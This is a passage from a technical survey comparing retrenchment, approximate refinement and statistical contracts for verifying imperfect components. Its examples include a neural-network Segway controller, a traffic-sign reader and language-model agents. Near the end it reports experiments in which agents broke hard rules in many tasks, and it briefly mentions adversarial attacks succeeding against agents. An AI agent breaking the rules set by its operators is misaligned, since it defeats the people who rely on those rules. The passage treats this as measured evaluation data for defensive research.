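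The other argument is that refinement also depends on human judgement. A concrete system made of two copies of the abstract system running in step is a flawless refinement, but nobody would find it useful. The comparison is limited, though, because users of the doubled system waste a machine but still get outputs that the specification allows, whereas users of the always-empty store lose their data even though its retrenchment is just as valid.

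Inspection works well for the queue because the concession for put fits on one line, and a warehouse manager could decide, once it was explained, whether a warning followed by an empty store is tolerable. A proof tool can check that the concession is true, but a person has to judge whether it is acceptable. This is reasonable as long as the concession is short and somebody competent reads it.

Exclusions are harder to inspect because a reader has to notice something that is missing. The EMPTY warning, for example, appears nowhere in the retrenchment of get. A careful reviewer can compare P with the list of the queue's states, notice that the empty queue is missing, and ask what happens there. This is quick with a few states, but omissions are easier to miss in a large system. The ordering by strength helps a little, since a reviewer can ask whether a weaker P or a stronger C would still be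 provable, but it cannot show that the strongest provable version is good enough for the application.

The timing of the concession matters too. If the customer and the developer agree on P, O and C before anyone builds the queue, the obligation is a test that the finished product can fail. A developer who writes them afterwards can adjust them until the proof goes through, and the result may approach the default retrenchment. Retrenchment theory permits either order, so the reply to the triviality objection succeeds for teams that fix and review their concessions, but it relies on their working practice rather than on the logic.

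Inspection also requires that someone can describe the exceptions. If the designer of the sign reader that misreads 12 signs in 10,000 does not know which signs it will misread, they can write little more than "the label is wrong" as the concession. That concession is true whenever the normal result fails, so it is the same as the default concession.

### Near misses and distant ones

The obligation does not measure how far a concession departs from the specification. Banach and colleagues point out that their original aim, which they call "almost-refinement", suggests nearness and farness, which a logical formula like theirs cannot express. A designer may write a distance into C, for instance that the digital controller's error is at most 0.06 where G allowed 0.05. But this concession has the same logical status as the one for the queue that loses ten numbers, because each makes one side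 of an "or" true.

The authors use this to argue for applying retrenchment more widely. If the obligation does not depend on how close two models are to refinement, it can also relate models that are nowhere near it, such as a system's designs before and after a major change in requirements. Such a relation can still bring some mathematical rigour to the change, provided that its P and C state something worth knowing.

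Banach's *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* (2023) later placed all three in a graded framework. He intended the framework for systems that sometimes follow an idealised model closely and sometimes depart far from it. His case study is a control system that actively protects a building during an earthquake. He chose it to be demanding, because the controller must respond to shaking that is hard to predict, and its design begins with continuous motion and ends with a computer that works in time steps and rounded numbers.

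## The view that closeness should be measured: approximate refinement

Approximate refinement uses a measure of distance, which retrenchment lacks, and has no stated exceptions. Engineers accept a component if every output is within a chosen tolerance ε of one that the specification allows. This suits components like the digital controller in the first section.

### Matching steps within a tolerance

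In 2007 Girard and Pappas introduced approximate versions of simulation for systems whose outputs have a distance d between them, such as positions or temperatures. Each state has an output, H_A(u) for an abstract state u and H_C(v) for a concrete state v. A retrieve relation G is an ε-approximate simulation if, whenever G(u, v) holds,

d(H_A(u), H_C(v)) ≤ ε

stepC(v, j, v′) ⇒ ∃u′ ( stepA(u, j, u′) ∧ G(u′, v′) )

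Related states must have outputs at most ε apart, and every concrete step must have an abstract step with the same input such that the resulting states are also related. *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) gives this definition. *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015) adds refinement's condition on initial states. A looser variant in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) lets the two inputs differ, up to a second tolerance.

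With ε = 0 the outputs must be equal, and the definition becomes ordinary simulation. For larger ε, the induction from the first section still shows that every concrete run has an abstract run of the same length, with outputs at most ε apart at every step.

G usually has to be stricter than "the outputs are within ε". Consider two carts at the same position, one at rest and one moving at 2 metres per second. If the output is the position, their outputs are equal now but 2 metres apart a second later. G must therefore compare the speeds as well, although they are not part of the output.

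ε can be found directly for the digital controller from the first section. Both systems start at 1 and take steps of 0.1 seconds. After k steps the exact state is 0.9048ᵏ and the digital one is 0.9ᵏ. Let G pair the two states with the same k. Each step leads from one such pair to the next, so the second condition holds. The gap is largest after ten steps, when the states are 0.3679 and 0.3487, so the smallest ε for which G is an approximate simulation is 0.0192.

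The smallest ε that works can serve as a distance between the two systems. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) adopts metrics of this kind from Girard and Pappas. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.0018. An engineer can therefore decide whether a closer match is worth a faster processor, whereas both versions fail exact refinement.

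### Counting mismatches in discrete systems

Many programs have outputs with no natural distance between them, but an engineer can still count how often they differ from the specification. Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, in *Simulation Distances* (2010), treat simulation as a game in which one player chooses steps of the concrete system and the other answers with steps of the specification. Under exact simulation, the second player loses as soon as no matching step exists. In their version, the second player may answer with a step that does not match, but receives a penalty. The distance can then be the average penalty per step in a long run, when both players play as well as they can. If a sensor should report every second but skips every tenth report, and the penalty for each skip is 1, the distance is 0.1.

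They call this the correctness distance and define two others. The coverage distance measures how much of the behavior allowed by the specification the concrete system omits, and the robustness distance measures how far a system can depart from its own description without violating the specification. Chatterjee and Prabhu later defined refinement metrics for timed systems, which measure how far apart in time matching events occur.

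Even with averaging, these distances do not distinguish the sign reader that misread 12 of 10,000 signs from one that is always wrong. The first player looks for the worst run, in which the reader receives one misread image again and again. Every step is then a mismatch, so the distance is 1 for both readers. The distance averages mismatches over the steps of that run, regardless of which signs drivers actually meet.

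Event-B, a formal method that describes a system by its state and the events that change it, also has an approximate refinement. Dupont and colleagues developed it in 2021 for systems with continuous behaviour. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (2023), distinguish two directions in this work. Upwards approximation refines an approximate system into an exact one, and downwards approximation does the reverse. They class their own method, which compares a neural network with the controller it replaces, as upwards approximation.

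### A network in place of a Segway controller

Attala and colleagues, at the University of York, use RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software whose diagrams have a precise mathematical meaning. Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that stays upright by adjusting its motors. One part of its software, the angle controller, receives the robot's tilt (the error) and a gyroscope reading (the difference), and outputs

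P·error + D·difference

Here P and D are constants, and P is unrelated to the within relation of retrenchment. The rest of the software combines this output with those of two other controllers and sets the motor speeds. The researchers replaced the angle controller with a neural network and kept everything else.

A trained network will not reproduce the formula exactly, so they define a relation called conf(ε). For a component Q and a specification S, Q conf(ε) S holds if Q refines a loosened version of S in which each output value may differ by up to ε from a value that S allows. Only the output values are loosened. The inputs, the order of the messages and the channels that carry them must still match exactly, so a network that answered before both inputs had arrived would fail for any ε.

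The angle controller keeps no state between rounds. If it computes the function f and the network computes g, conf(ε) reduces to |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x. A specification with a band of allowed outputs, as in the second section, gives the same inequality. With conf(ε), however, the specification still contains f, so readers need not work out which part of a band is a real requirement and which is an allowance for the network.

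The main theorem combines the relation with exact refinement:

S ⊑ T ∧ Q conf(ε) T ⇒ Q conf(ε) S

If T refines S, and Q conforms to T within ε, then Q conforms to S within the same ε. Suppose S allows any output from 1 to 2, T always outputs 1.5, Q outputs 1.53, and ε is 0.05. Q conforms to T within ε because 1.53 is within 0.05 of 1.5. S also allows 1.5, so Q conforms to S within ε too. In general, S allows every output that T allows, so any output within ε of one T allows is also within ε of one S allows.

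A team can therefore do all its exact refinement first and introduce the tolerance in the last step, much as Boiten and Derrick recommend for their compromises. Before replacing the angle controller, the York researchers used exact refinement to separate it from the larger controller that contained it. Two consecutive approximate steps are harder to combine because conf(ε) is not transitive, as Attala (2023) acknowledges in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*.

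### What the check of cells establishes

To prove conformance for a particular network, Attala and colleagues use Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. Marabou takes a network, a range for each input and conditions on the output, and either returns an input in the range whose output meets the conditions or reports that none exists. The inequality for conf(ε) compares the network with a formula that varies with the input, so the researchers divide the inputs into small cells and compare the network with fixed numbers in each cell.

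Their lemma uses the letter c for both the number of intervals and their width. Let N be the number of intervals for each input, and w the width of an interval. Two inputs then give N² square cells. Take a cell in which the error runs from a to a + w and the difference from b to b + w, and assume that neither P nor D is negative. The controller's smallest and largest outputs in the cell are

L = P·a + D·b

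U = P·(a + w) + D·(b + w) = L + (P + D)·w

Under the lemma, Marabou searches the cell for a network output y with y ≤ L − ε or y ≥ U + ε. If it finds none, then L − ε < y < U + ε throughout the cell. The controller's output f(x) lies between L and U, so

y − f(x) < (U + ε) − L = ε + (P + D)·w

f(x) − y < U − (L − ε) = ε + (P + D)·w

The check therefore establishes a tolerance of ε + (P + D)·w, not the ε stated in the lemma. For example, if P = D = 1, ε = 0.01 and w = 0.1, then the cell where both inputs run from 0 to 0.1 has L = 0 and U = 0.2. A network that outputs 0.2 everywhere in this cell passes, but the controller outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, so the network is off by twenty times ε. The mistake is in one line of the proof in Attala's thesis, where the controller's output at the actual input is replaced with its outputs at the corners of the cell. The thesis justifies this step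 by propositional logic, but the new condition is easier to satisfy than the old one.

Swapping the corners fixes this. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) do so in a follow-up, *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, which also formalises the relation in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their version works for any controller whose output rises with its inputs. It includes a small extra margin, η, because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities.

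| | Lemma of 2023 | Theorem of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou searches for an output y with | y ≤ L − ε or y ≥ U + ε | y ≤ U − ε − η or y ≥ L + ε + η |
| If it finds none, the network is within | ε + (P + D)·w | ε + η |

For the Segway, they let both inputs run from 0 to 1, used 100 intervals per input and set η to 0.000001. They report ε = 0.085, so the tolerance is 0.085001, and η makes no practical difference. If the output also runs from 0 to 1, the network may be off by about 8.5 per cent of the range.

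The corrected check needs narrow cells. The output of even a perfect copy of the controller varies by (P + D)·w within a cell, so the copy passes only if (P + D)·w is less than ε + η. With P + D = 1 and 100 intervals, no network can pass for ε below about 0.01. Doubling the number of intervals per input multiplies the number of cells by four for two inputs and by 32 for five.

### How much the Segway example proves

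The network in the Segway study has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node. Attala lists all five of its trained numbers. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network therefore computes

h = max(0, 1.22838·error + 0.132874·difference + 0.125424)

output = max(0, 0.744636·h − 0.107753)

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h is never 0, and the two lines simplify to

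output = max(0, 0.915·error + 0.099·difference − 0.014)

So the network is almost the original formula with slightly different constants. The gap between two such functions is largest at one of a few corner points, which an engineer could check by hand. The example therefore tests the definitions, theorems and translations far more than the verifier's capacity. The network also replaces two multiplications and an addition with a longer calculation. Networks are more attractive where the exact controller needs a lot of computation or storage. Attala cites an aircraft collision avoidance system in which a network needed about a thousandth of the storage of the earlier version.

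The researchers also used Isabelle to prove that, in the original software as a whole, the motor speeds equal the tilt multiplied by P when the tilt is within its permitted range and all the other constants are zero. By conformance, the speeds in the version with the network equal this product within a tolerance under the same conditions. A trained network has its constants built into its weights, so the result carries over only for values of P and D for which the network has passed the check.

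Other parts of the work give weaker evidence than a proof. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model, found exact refinement in both directions between the network and the controller, but only for a version of the network with discretised values. Attala also wrote the network in Java, C++ and Python and ran the programs on 30,000 inputs, where their outputs differed by at most 0.000001. These runs test the number format that programs actually use, whereas the conformance proof is about ideal real numbers. None of the work covers the robot's physics, including the mass, motors and wheels that affect whether a Segway stays upright when its angle controller is off by 0.085.

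According to TorchLean's *Runtime Approximation*, the documentation for a library of proofs about neural networks, a proof over real numbers does not apply to a program that rounds to 32 bits until someone has separately proved a bound on the rounding error. The library passes such a bound from each operation in the network to the next. For the Segway, this would mean adding a rounding bound to the 0.085.

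### Larger networks

The York method accepts networks of any width and depth, provided each node is connected to all nodes in the next layer and uses ReLU. In practice, however, theorem provers such as Isabelle cannot replace Marabou for large networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down may crash a theorem prover, since even small networks have tens of millions of parameters. If the inputs are images, the resulting formula can contain millions of variables and constraints. The number of cells is also an obstacle, because an image of only 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and two intervals per pixel would already give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells.

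Researchers therefore use a specialised verifier to prove a property of the network, and a theorem prover to apply that property in a proof about the whole system. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) connects Vehicle, a language for specifying networks, to four theorem provers, and proves in each that a simple system with a network controller stays safe for unlimited time. It also includes a safety proof for a model of a medical device. These proofs start from a safety property and don't need an earlier controller for comparison, which is the main precondition of conf(ε).

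The division works only if the verifier's answers are reliable. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a version that performs about as well as the leading tools and can produce certificates for its claims that no counterexample exists. *A certified proof checker for deep neural network verification* (2025) presents a checker for these certificates, written in the theorem prover Imandra and fully proved correct. An engineer can then trust a verified result without trusting the verifier's code. But the checker does not establish that the engineer
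 posed the right queries. Marabou could have answered every query from the 2023 lemma correctly, and the network's error could still have exceeded ε.

### When no error is small

Even with numerical outputs, a tolerance works poorly where the specification jumps. Suppose a controller must reduce a motor command from 0.8 to 0 as soon as the tilt exceeds a limit. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so its outputs just below and just above the limit are nearly the same. On at least one side it is therefore off by about 0.4 or more, however well it was trained. The Segway software does stop its motors when the tilt is too large, but an ordinary program outside the network makes that decision.

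Class labels are discrete, so the sign reader outputs "stop" or "speed limit" and nothing in between. The simplest distance gives 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. With this distance, if ε is less than 1, approximate refinement is the same as exact refinement, and a single misread sign violates it. If ε is 1 or more, every reader satisfies it, including one that is always wrong.

An engineer could grade the mistakes by assigning a distance of 1 to confusing two similar speed limits and 100 to missing a stop sign. This ranks the errors sensibly, but ε has to cover the worst one that ever occurs, so a sign reader that misses one stop sign in a million gets the same ε as one that misses all of them. Object detectors raise a similar problem. A detector that places a pedestrian 0.3 metres from the true position has an error of 0.3 metres, but if it does not report the pedestrian at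 all, there is no second position to measure from, and the engineer can only choose a penalty by judgement.

Definitions of approximate simulation often exclude such cases. *Hybrid automata* are models that combine continuous motion with switches between modes, such as a heater turning on or off. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) defines approximate simulation so that two hybrid automata can be related within ε only if they have the same modes and the same switches, which means the tolerance applies only to the continuous part.

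One way around the problem is to measure the scores from which a classifier picks its label. In an example from TorchLean, a proof over real numbers shows that one class's score is at least 0.05 higher than another's for every input in a certain range. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.01, the gap is still at least 0.03 and the label stays the same. This preserves the ideal network's label even when that label is wrong, such as when the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

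Another option is to return to exact refinement with a specification that allows several choices. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a network has three outputs, and the largest determines whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. The specification permits any of these actions under stated safety conditions. The proof shows that the controller refines this specification, in a slightly relaxed sense that ignores the three outputs. The proof needs no measure of distance between braking and accelerating, because someone has written down when each is safe. For the sign reader, the same approach would require a definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels.

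Programs can also be compared without measuring the distance between their outputs. Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016), in *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*, call the set of inputs that a program handles correctly its competence domain. For programs that always give the same output for the same input, one program is "more-correct" than another if its competence domain includes the other's. A new sign reader that correctly reads every sign the old one could, and some others, therefore works at least as well whatever signs a driver meets. But if it reads a thousand more signs and misreads one that the old reader got right, neither is more-correct.

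For probabilistic systems, researchers apply the tolerance to probabilities instead of outputs. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) defines a relation in which matched states must have identical labels, but the probabilities of their next steps may differ by up to ε. An ideal reader that is always right and a real one that is wrong with probability 0.0012 are related for ε = 0.0012, because their "correct answer" states match and the chances of reaching them are 1 and 0.9988. Unlike the other distances, this one distinguishes a reader that is rarely wrong from one that is always wrong. However, the probabilities must be known, and for the sign reader 0.0012 is only the error rate in one trial of 10,000 signs.

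## The view that only the failure rate can be bounded: statistical contracts

The sign reader misread 12 of 10,000 signs in its trial. A statistical contract uses the results of such a trial to bound the failure rate in future use. The argument for these contracts is that, for most learned components, engineers cannot prove a list of exceptions or a largest error, but they can run the component on a sample of inputs and count the failures.

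Counting failures is also easier than writing a specification, because almost anyone can look at a photograph of a sign and tell whether the label is right. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) recommends statistical guarantees because failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find. Assessors can sometimes argue that conventional safety software may have no faults at all, but this argument is implausible for a neural network. The paper notes that a classifier's chance of failure, weighted by the operating distribution as in the first section, is the "probability of failure on demand" that safety engineers know from the standard IEC 61508.

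### The terms of the contract

Let D be the operating distribution, A an assumption about the inputs, and Allowed(x) the set of outputs that the specification accepts for the input x. A component f meets the contract if

Pr[ f(x) ∉ Allowed(x) | A(x) ] ≤ δ, for x drawn from D

and if a test procedure with confidence level 1−β has established this. For the sign reader, A could be "it is daylight and the lens is clean", D the signs that drivers meet in one country, δ 0.2 per cent and β 5 per cent.

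Researchers treat the assumption A in two ways. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, counts a run as satisfying the contract if "A implies the guarantee" is true, so every run that violates A counts as a success. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers only runs in which A holds, as the formula above does. Suppose A holds in one drive out of a hundred, and the component fails in half of those drives. It satisfies the first kind of contract with probability 99.5 per cent and the second with probability 50 per cent. A buyer relying on the component when A holds needs the second figure.

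### What failure-free tests establish

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and certifies the component only if it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability is θ, it passes with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. A component with θ above δ therefore passes with a probability below (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to β gives the bound:

(1 − δ)ⁿ = β, so δ = 1 − β^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/β)/n

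For 95 per cent confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can certify a failure probability of at most 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure and is not the probability that this particular component meets the bound. If a supplier submits a hundred sign readers that each fail slightly more often than 0.1 per cent of the time, about five will pass by luck and receive false certificates.

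Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the failure probability δ. With δ at 0.1 per cent, raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of clean tests needed from 3,000 to about 6,900. Lowering δ to 0.01 per cent at 95 per cent confidence increases it to 30,000.

If the component fails some tests, the tester finds the largest θ at which that many failures or fewer would still occur with probability at least β. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 12 failures in 10,000 tests, it is about 0.19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The sign reader therefore meets a contract with δ = 0.2 per cent, provided the 10,000 signs were independent draws from D. Ten thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive would not qualify, because they might show the same fifty signs repeatedly.

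By the same arithmetic, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an aircraft control or similar system has a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that only just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure, which is over a million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000.

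They discuss one exception, a system that receives one input per day and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input. Testing it would take only 1.3 years. But flight controls process ten or more inputs per second.

Redundancy does not remove the problem either. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per execution. If they fail independently, the probability that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence it could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻². Showing that simultaneous failures are rare enough would take tests as long as the original ones. They also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

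Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Statistical contracts therefore suit components for which a failure probability of 0.1 or 0.01 per cent is good enough, perhaps because another part of the system catches the errors.

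### From every input to most inputs

A statistical contract replaces refinement's "for every input" with "for most inputs drawn from a distribution D". The confidence level weakens the guarantee further, because the test procedure gives the right verdict for most, but not all, samples of test inputs.

When engineers replace a guarantee for every input with a bound on the failure rate, they can no longer guarantee the result for any particular input. A sign reader with a failure probability of 0.1 per cent may misread the stop sign at one junction every time. A commuter who passes this junction daily then experiences a failure every day, although the contract holds for drivers as a whole. Proofs that rely on the specification also become weaker. Suppose someone has proved that a car with a perfect sign reader stops at every stop sign. If the contract bounds the failure probability by δ, the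 proof shows only that the car stops at a randomly drawn sign with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the chance of at least one failure grows with every further sign.

### Relations with both a tolerance and a probability

Some simulation relations include probabilities, such as the one in the previous section that lets the probabilities of matched steps differ slightly. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua, 2011) gives a one-sided version, in which the second system must be able to reach matching states with at least the first system's probability minus a fixed allowance. A computer can efficiently calculate the smallest allowance that works.

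A statistical contract may need two numbers, a tolerance and the probability of exceeding it. Suppose an ideal thermometer displays the exact temperature, and a real one adds a new, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees to each reading. No tolerance ε covers every reading, because a normal distribution has no largest error. If the real reading must equal the ideal one, the real thermometer fails practically always. With a tolerance of 0.2 degrees, the probability of a larger error is 4.6 per cent, and with 0.3 degrees it is 0.27 per cent.

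*Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) defines a relation between two systems with two tolerances, ε and δ. Related states must have outputs at most ε apart. After each step, it must be possible to pair the random outcomes of the two systems so that the new states are also related with probability at least 1 − δ. An engineer can then design a controller for a simple model, transfer it to a realistic one, and calculate how much the guarantee weakens. The researchers tried this on two examples from smart buildings.

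Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard took a similar approach to ordinary programs in 2013 with Rely, a language for software that runs on hardware with occasional errors. A programmer can annotate a function with 0.99·R(x), which means its result is correct with probability at least 0.99 times the probability that x was correct. Rely's analysis checks these annotations against the known error rate of each machine operation. Nuzzo and co-authors' stochastic assume-guarantee contracts allow probabilities in both the assumption and the guarantee, as in "the voltage stays below 5 volts with probability at least 0.99".

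All these methods take the probabilities from a model or a hardware data sheet. The sign reader has neither, because its errors come from training. Its developers have to estimate the probabilities from tests, so a statistical contract also needs β.

### Choosing the rate and measuring the tolerance

With conformal prediction, an engineer chooses the failure probability first and obtains the tolerance from data. Take a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The engineer runs it on 999 examples that it did not see in training and sorts the errors by size. If the next example comes independently from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It is therefore no larger than the 990th smallest recorded error with a probability of at least 99 per cent. If that recorded error is 0.8 metres, the engineer can use ε = 0.8 metres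 with δ = 1 per cent. In general, with n examples, ε is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs no knowledge of how the network works or of how its errors are distributed. With class labels, the component outputs a set, such as "stop or no entry", that is large enough to contain the right label with the chosen probability. The braking system then has to cope with ambiguous answers.

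The 99 per cent is an average over possible sets of 999 examples, and an unlucky set gives a tolerance that later errors exceed more often. For a contract with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer should use the 995th smallest error. Using the largest error gives the same bound as clean tests do. After 3,000 examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of future errors will exceed the largest one recorded. Approximate refinement needs a proof that ε covers every input, whereas 3,000 measurements are enough here for a tolerance that covers most of them.

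### A retrenchment with a rate

Retrenchment states what may happen in an exception but not how often. The following combination with a statistical contract is an illustration. A designer keeps the retrenchment obligation with its relations G, P, O and C. Let Normal mean that the abstract system has a step that restores G and satisfies O. The designer then adds

Pr[ ¬Normal | G(u, v) ∧ P(i, j, u, v) ] ≤ δ

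where the probability is over the states and inputs that occur in use. This limits how often the system needs the concession. A limit on the probability of C itself would be too strict, because C can also be true of a normal step.

The queue's concession for put does not distinguish a warehouse that overflows once a year from one that overflows every hour, but the added condition does. The condition matters even more for the sign reader, whose only concession was "the label is wrong". With δ = 0.2 per cent, a reader that is always wrong now fails.

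The designer can also bound the rate of each kind of error separately. Suppose that, of the 12 errors in the trial, 11 confused two speed limits and one was a missed stop sign. Then, with 95 per cent confidence that both bounds hold, at most 0.2 per cent of signs lead to a confused speed limit and at most 0.06 per cent to a missed stop sign. A reviewer can judge these two figures more easily than a single rate for all errors.

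The within relation P still leaves a loophole, because a designer who uses it to exclude night-time driving from the comparison will report a lower failure rate for the same software. The contract should therefore also limit how often P is false in use. For systems with memory, such as the queue, the designer also needs a distribution over states, and the states depend on earlier steps.

### Contracts for language-model agents

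A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The same request can lead to different actions on different occasions. Bhardwaj's framework, which Bhardwaj and colleagues restate in full, gives such an agent a contract with preconditions, hard rules, soft rules and recovery actions. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two conditions hold for sessions that meet the preconditions. First, with probability at least p, the agent never breaks a hard rule. Second, with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys drops below 1 − δ, it recovers within k turns.

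This δ is an allowed deviation, so it resembles the tolerance ε more than a failure probability. With (0.95, 0.1, 3), at least 95 per cent of sessions must have no hard violations, and in at least 95 per cent of sessions, any drop below 90 per cent compliance with the soft rules must end within three turns. The definition combines a restriction on when it applies, a tolerance, an allowance for temporary exceptions and a probability.

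Other researchers have interpreted the same three parameters differently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes 1 − δ as a confidence level and k as a window length. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, requires the success rate over k consecutive observations to exceed p and a measure of behavioural drift to stay below δ. A buyer who sees only the three numbers could therefore interpret them as any of three different guarantees.

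In Bhardwaj's first evaluation, seven models went through 1,980 sessions and complied with the hard rules in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. The contracts also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Bhardwaj and colleagues caution that those agents could not report soft violations, so this comparison shows the value of having any detector.

Their new experiment comprised 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Two agents worked on each task in turn, and ordinary code scored the results. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent broke a hard rule in 39.4 per cent of these tasks and the second in 37.2 per cent. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed in 14.6 per cent of tasks, but both failed in 36.3 per cent. Of the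 2,418 tasks in which at least one agent failed, both failed in 2,177, or 90 per cent.

A failure of the first agent can cause the second to fail, but the researchers found a similar overlap in failures between agents that never saw each other's work. A second copy of a model therefore adds little as a check on the first. This result agrees with Knight and Leveson's finding for human programmers.

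For the pair with the same model, the researchers' method certifies with 95 per cent confidence that both agents keep the hard rules in at least 58.2 per cent of tasks, which as a statistical contract means a failure probability of up to 42 per cent. Mistral Small is not a leading model, and a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent gave failure rates of 1.7 per cent for that agent and 5.9 per cent for the second. Both rates are still far above the 0.1 per cent from the 3,000 clean tests.

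Bhardwaj and colleagues also deal with teams that stop testing as soon as the results look good. Such a team has many chances to certify a bad agent, so the usual confidence level no longer holds. In their method, the team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. To show that an agent succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time, the team can multiply the stake by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 80 per cent, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the team looks. The team can therefore certify the agent once the stake reaches 20. This takes at least 26 successes, compared with 14 tests without a failure if the number of tests is fixed in advance. In 8,000 simulated series with a true rate of 80 per cent, this rule wrongly certified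 the agent 4.7 per cent of the time.

The certificates apply only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. The version matters because compliance can rise or fall from one to the next. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the expiry times and exact contents of the data they receive, found that compliance went from 23 to 71 to 49 to 75 per cent across a series of GPT versions.

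The claim that only a failure rate can be bounded is true of some tasks and false of others. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must submit a proof with each tool call, and a checker allows the call only if the proof is valid. Under four assumptions, every execution then complies with the contract at every moment, whatever the agent requests. The method suits rules that can be stated exactly, such as a spending limit, but it cannot establish that a photograph shows a stop sign.

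### When the operating distribution is unknown or hostile

The most serious objection to statistical contracts is that nobody knows the input distribution D. Testers sample the roads available to them, but the manufacturer may sell the car in another country. Three thousand successful tests in summer provide no evidence about how the car will handle signs covered in snow.

One reply is to limit how far use may differ from testing. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most r·δ, because it is the sum of the probabilities of the failing inputs. With r = 5, a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 0.5 per cent. But someone has to justify the value of r, and r is infinite if an input that can occur in use never occurs in the test distribution.

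Testers can also certify each condition separately. If the sign reader fails on at most 0.1 per cent of signs by day and at most 0.1 per cent at night, the bound holds for any mixture of day and night driving. For twenty such conditions and 95 per cent confidence in all the bounds together, each condition needs about 6,000 failure-free tests, or 120,000 in total. Testers would still be uncertain about which signs drivers meet within each condition.

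Other replies involve watching the component in use. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a probabilistic model from records of an agent's behaviour, estimates the chance that the agent will remain safe, and raises an alarm when this falls below a threshold. Because the estimate comes from past records, it too can be wrong under new conditions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only proportionally. They admit that this requires a measure of distance between behaviours, which nobody has for the meanings of sentences. They also name versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some change in the distribution, but nobody has yet extended these to their layered contracts for agents.

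None of these replies is enough against an attacker who looks for failing inputs. A failure probability of 0.1 per cent is no protection if the attacker can find one failing input and use it every time. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues cite attack success rates above 84 per cent on a security benchmark for agents.

As a partial defence, a person can confirm the label of each sampled photograph and a verifier can prove that no small alteration of the image changes it. After 3,000 successes, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that, for at least 99.9 per cent of photographs drawn from D, no alteration of that size causes a misreading. But as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues note, such verifiers can handle only a limited number of neurons or of altered inputs. The proofs also do not cover larger alterations, such as a large poster that an attacker sticks over the sign.

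## Does writing down exceptions help real developments?

An engineer who has proved a refinement between idealised models can use an ordinary document to list how the real product differs, such as by having a five-entry log or a 32-bit counter. In retrenchment, the engineer puts the same differences into a proof obligation. Opinions differ on whether the extra work achieves anything that the document would not, and most of the evidence comes from one product, the Mondex electronic purse.

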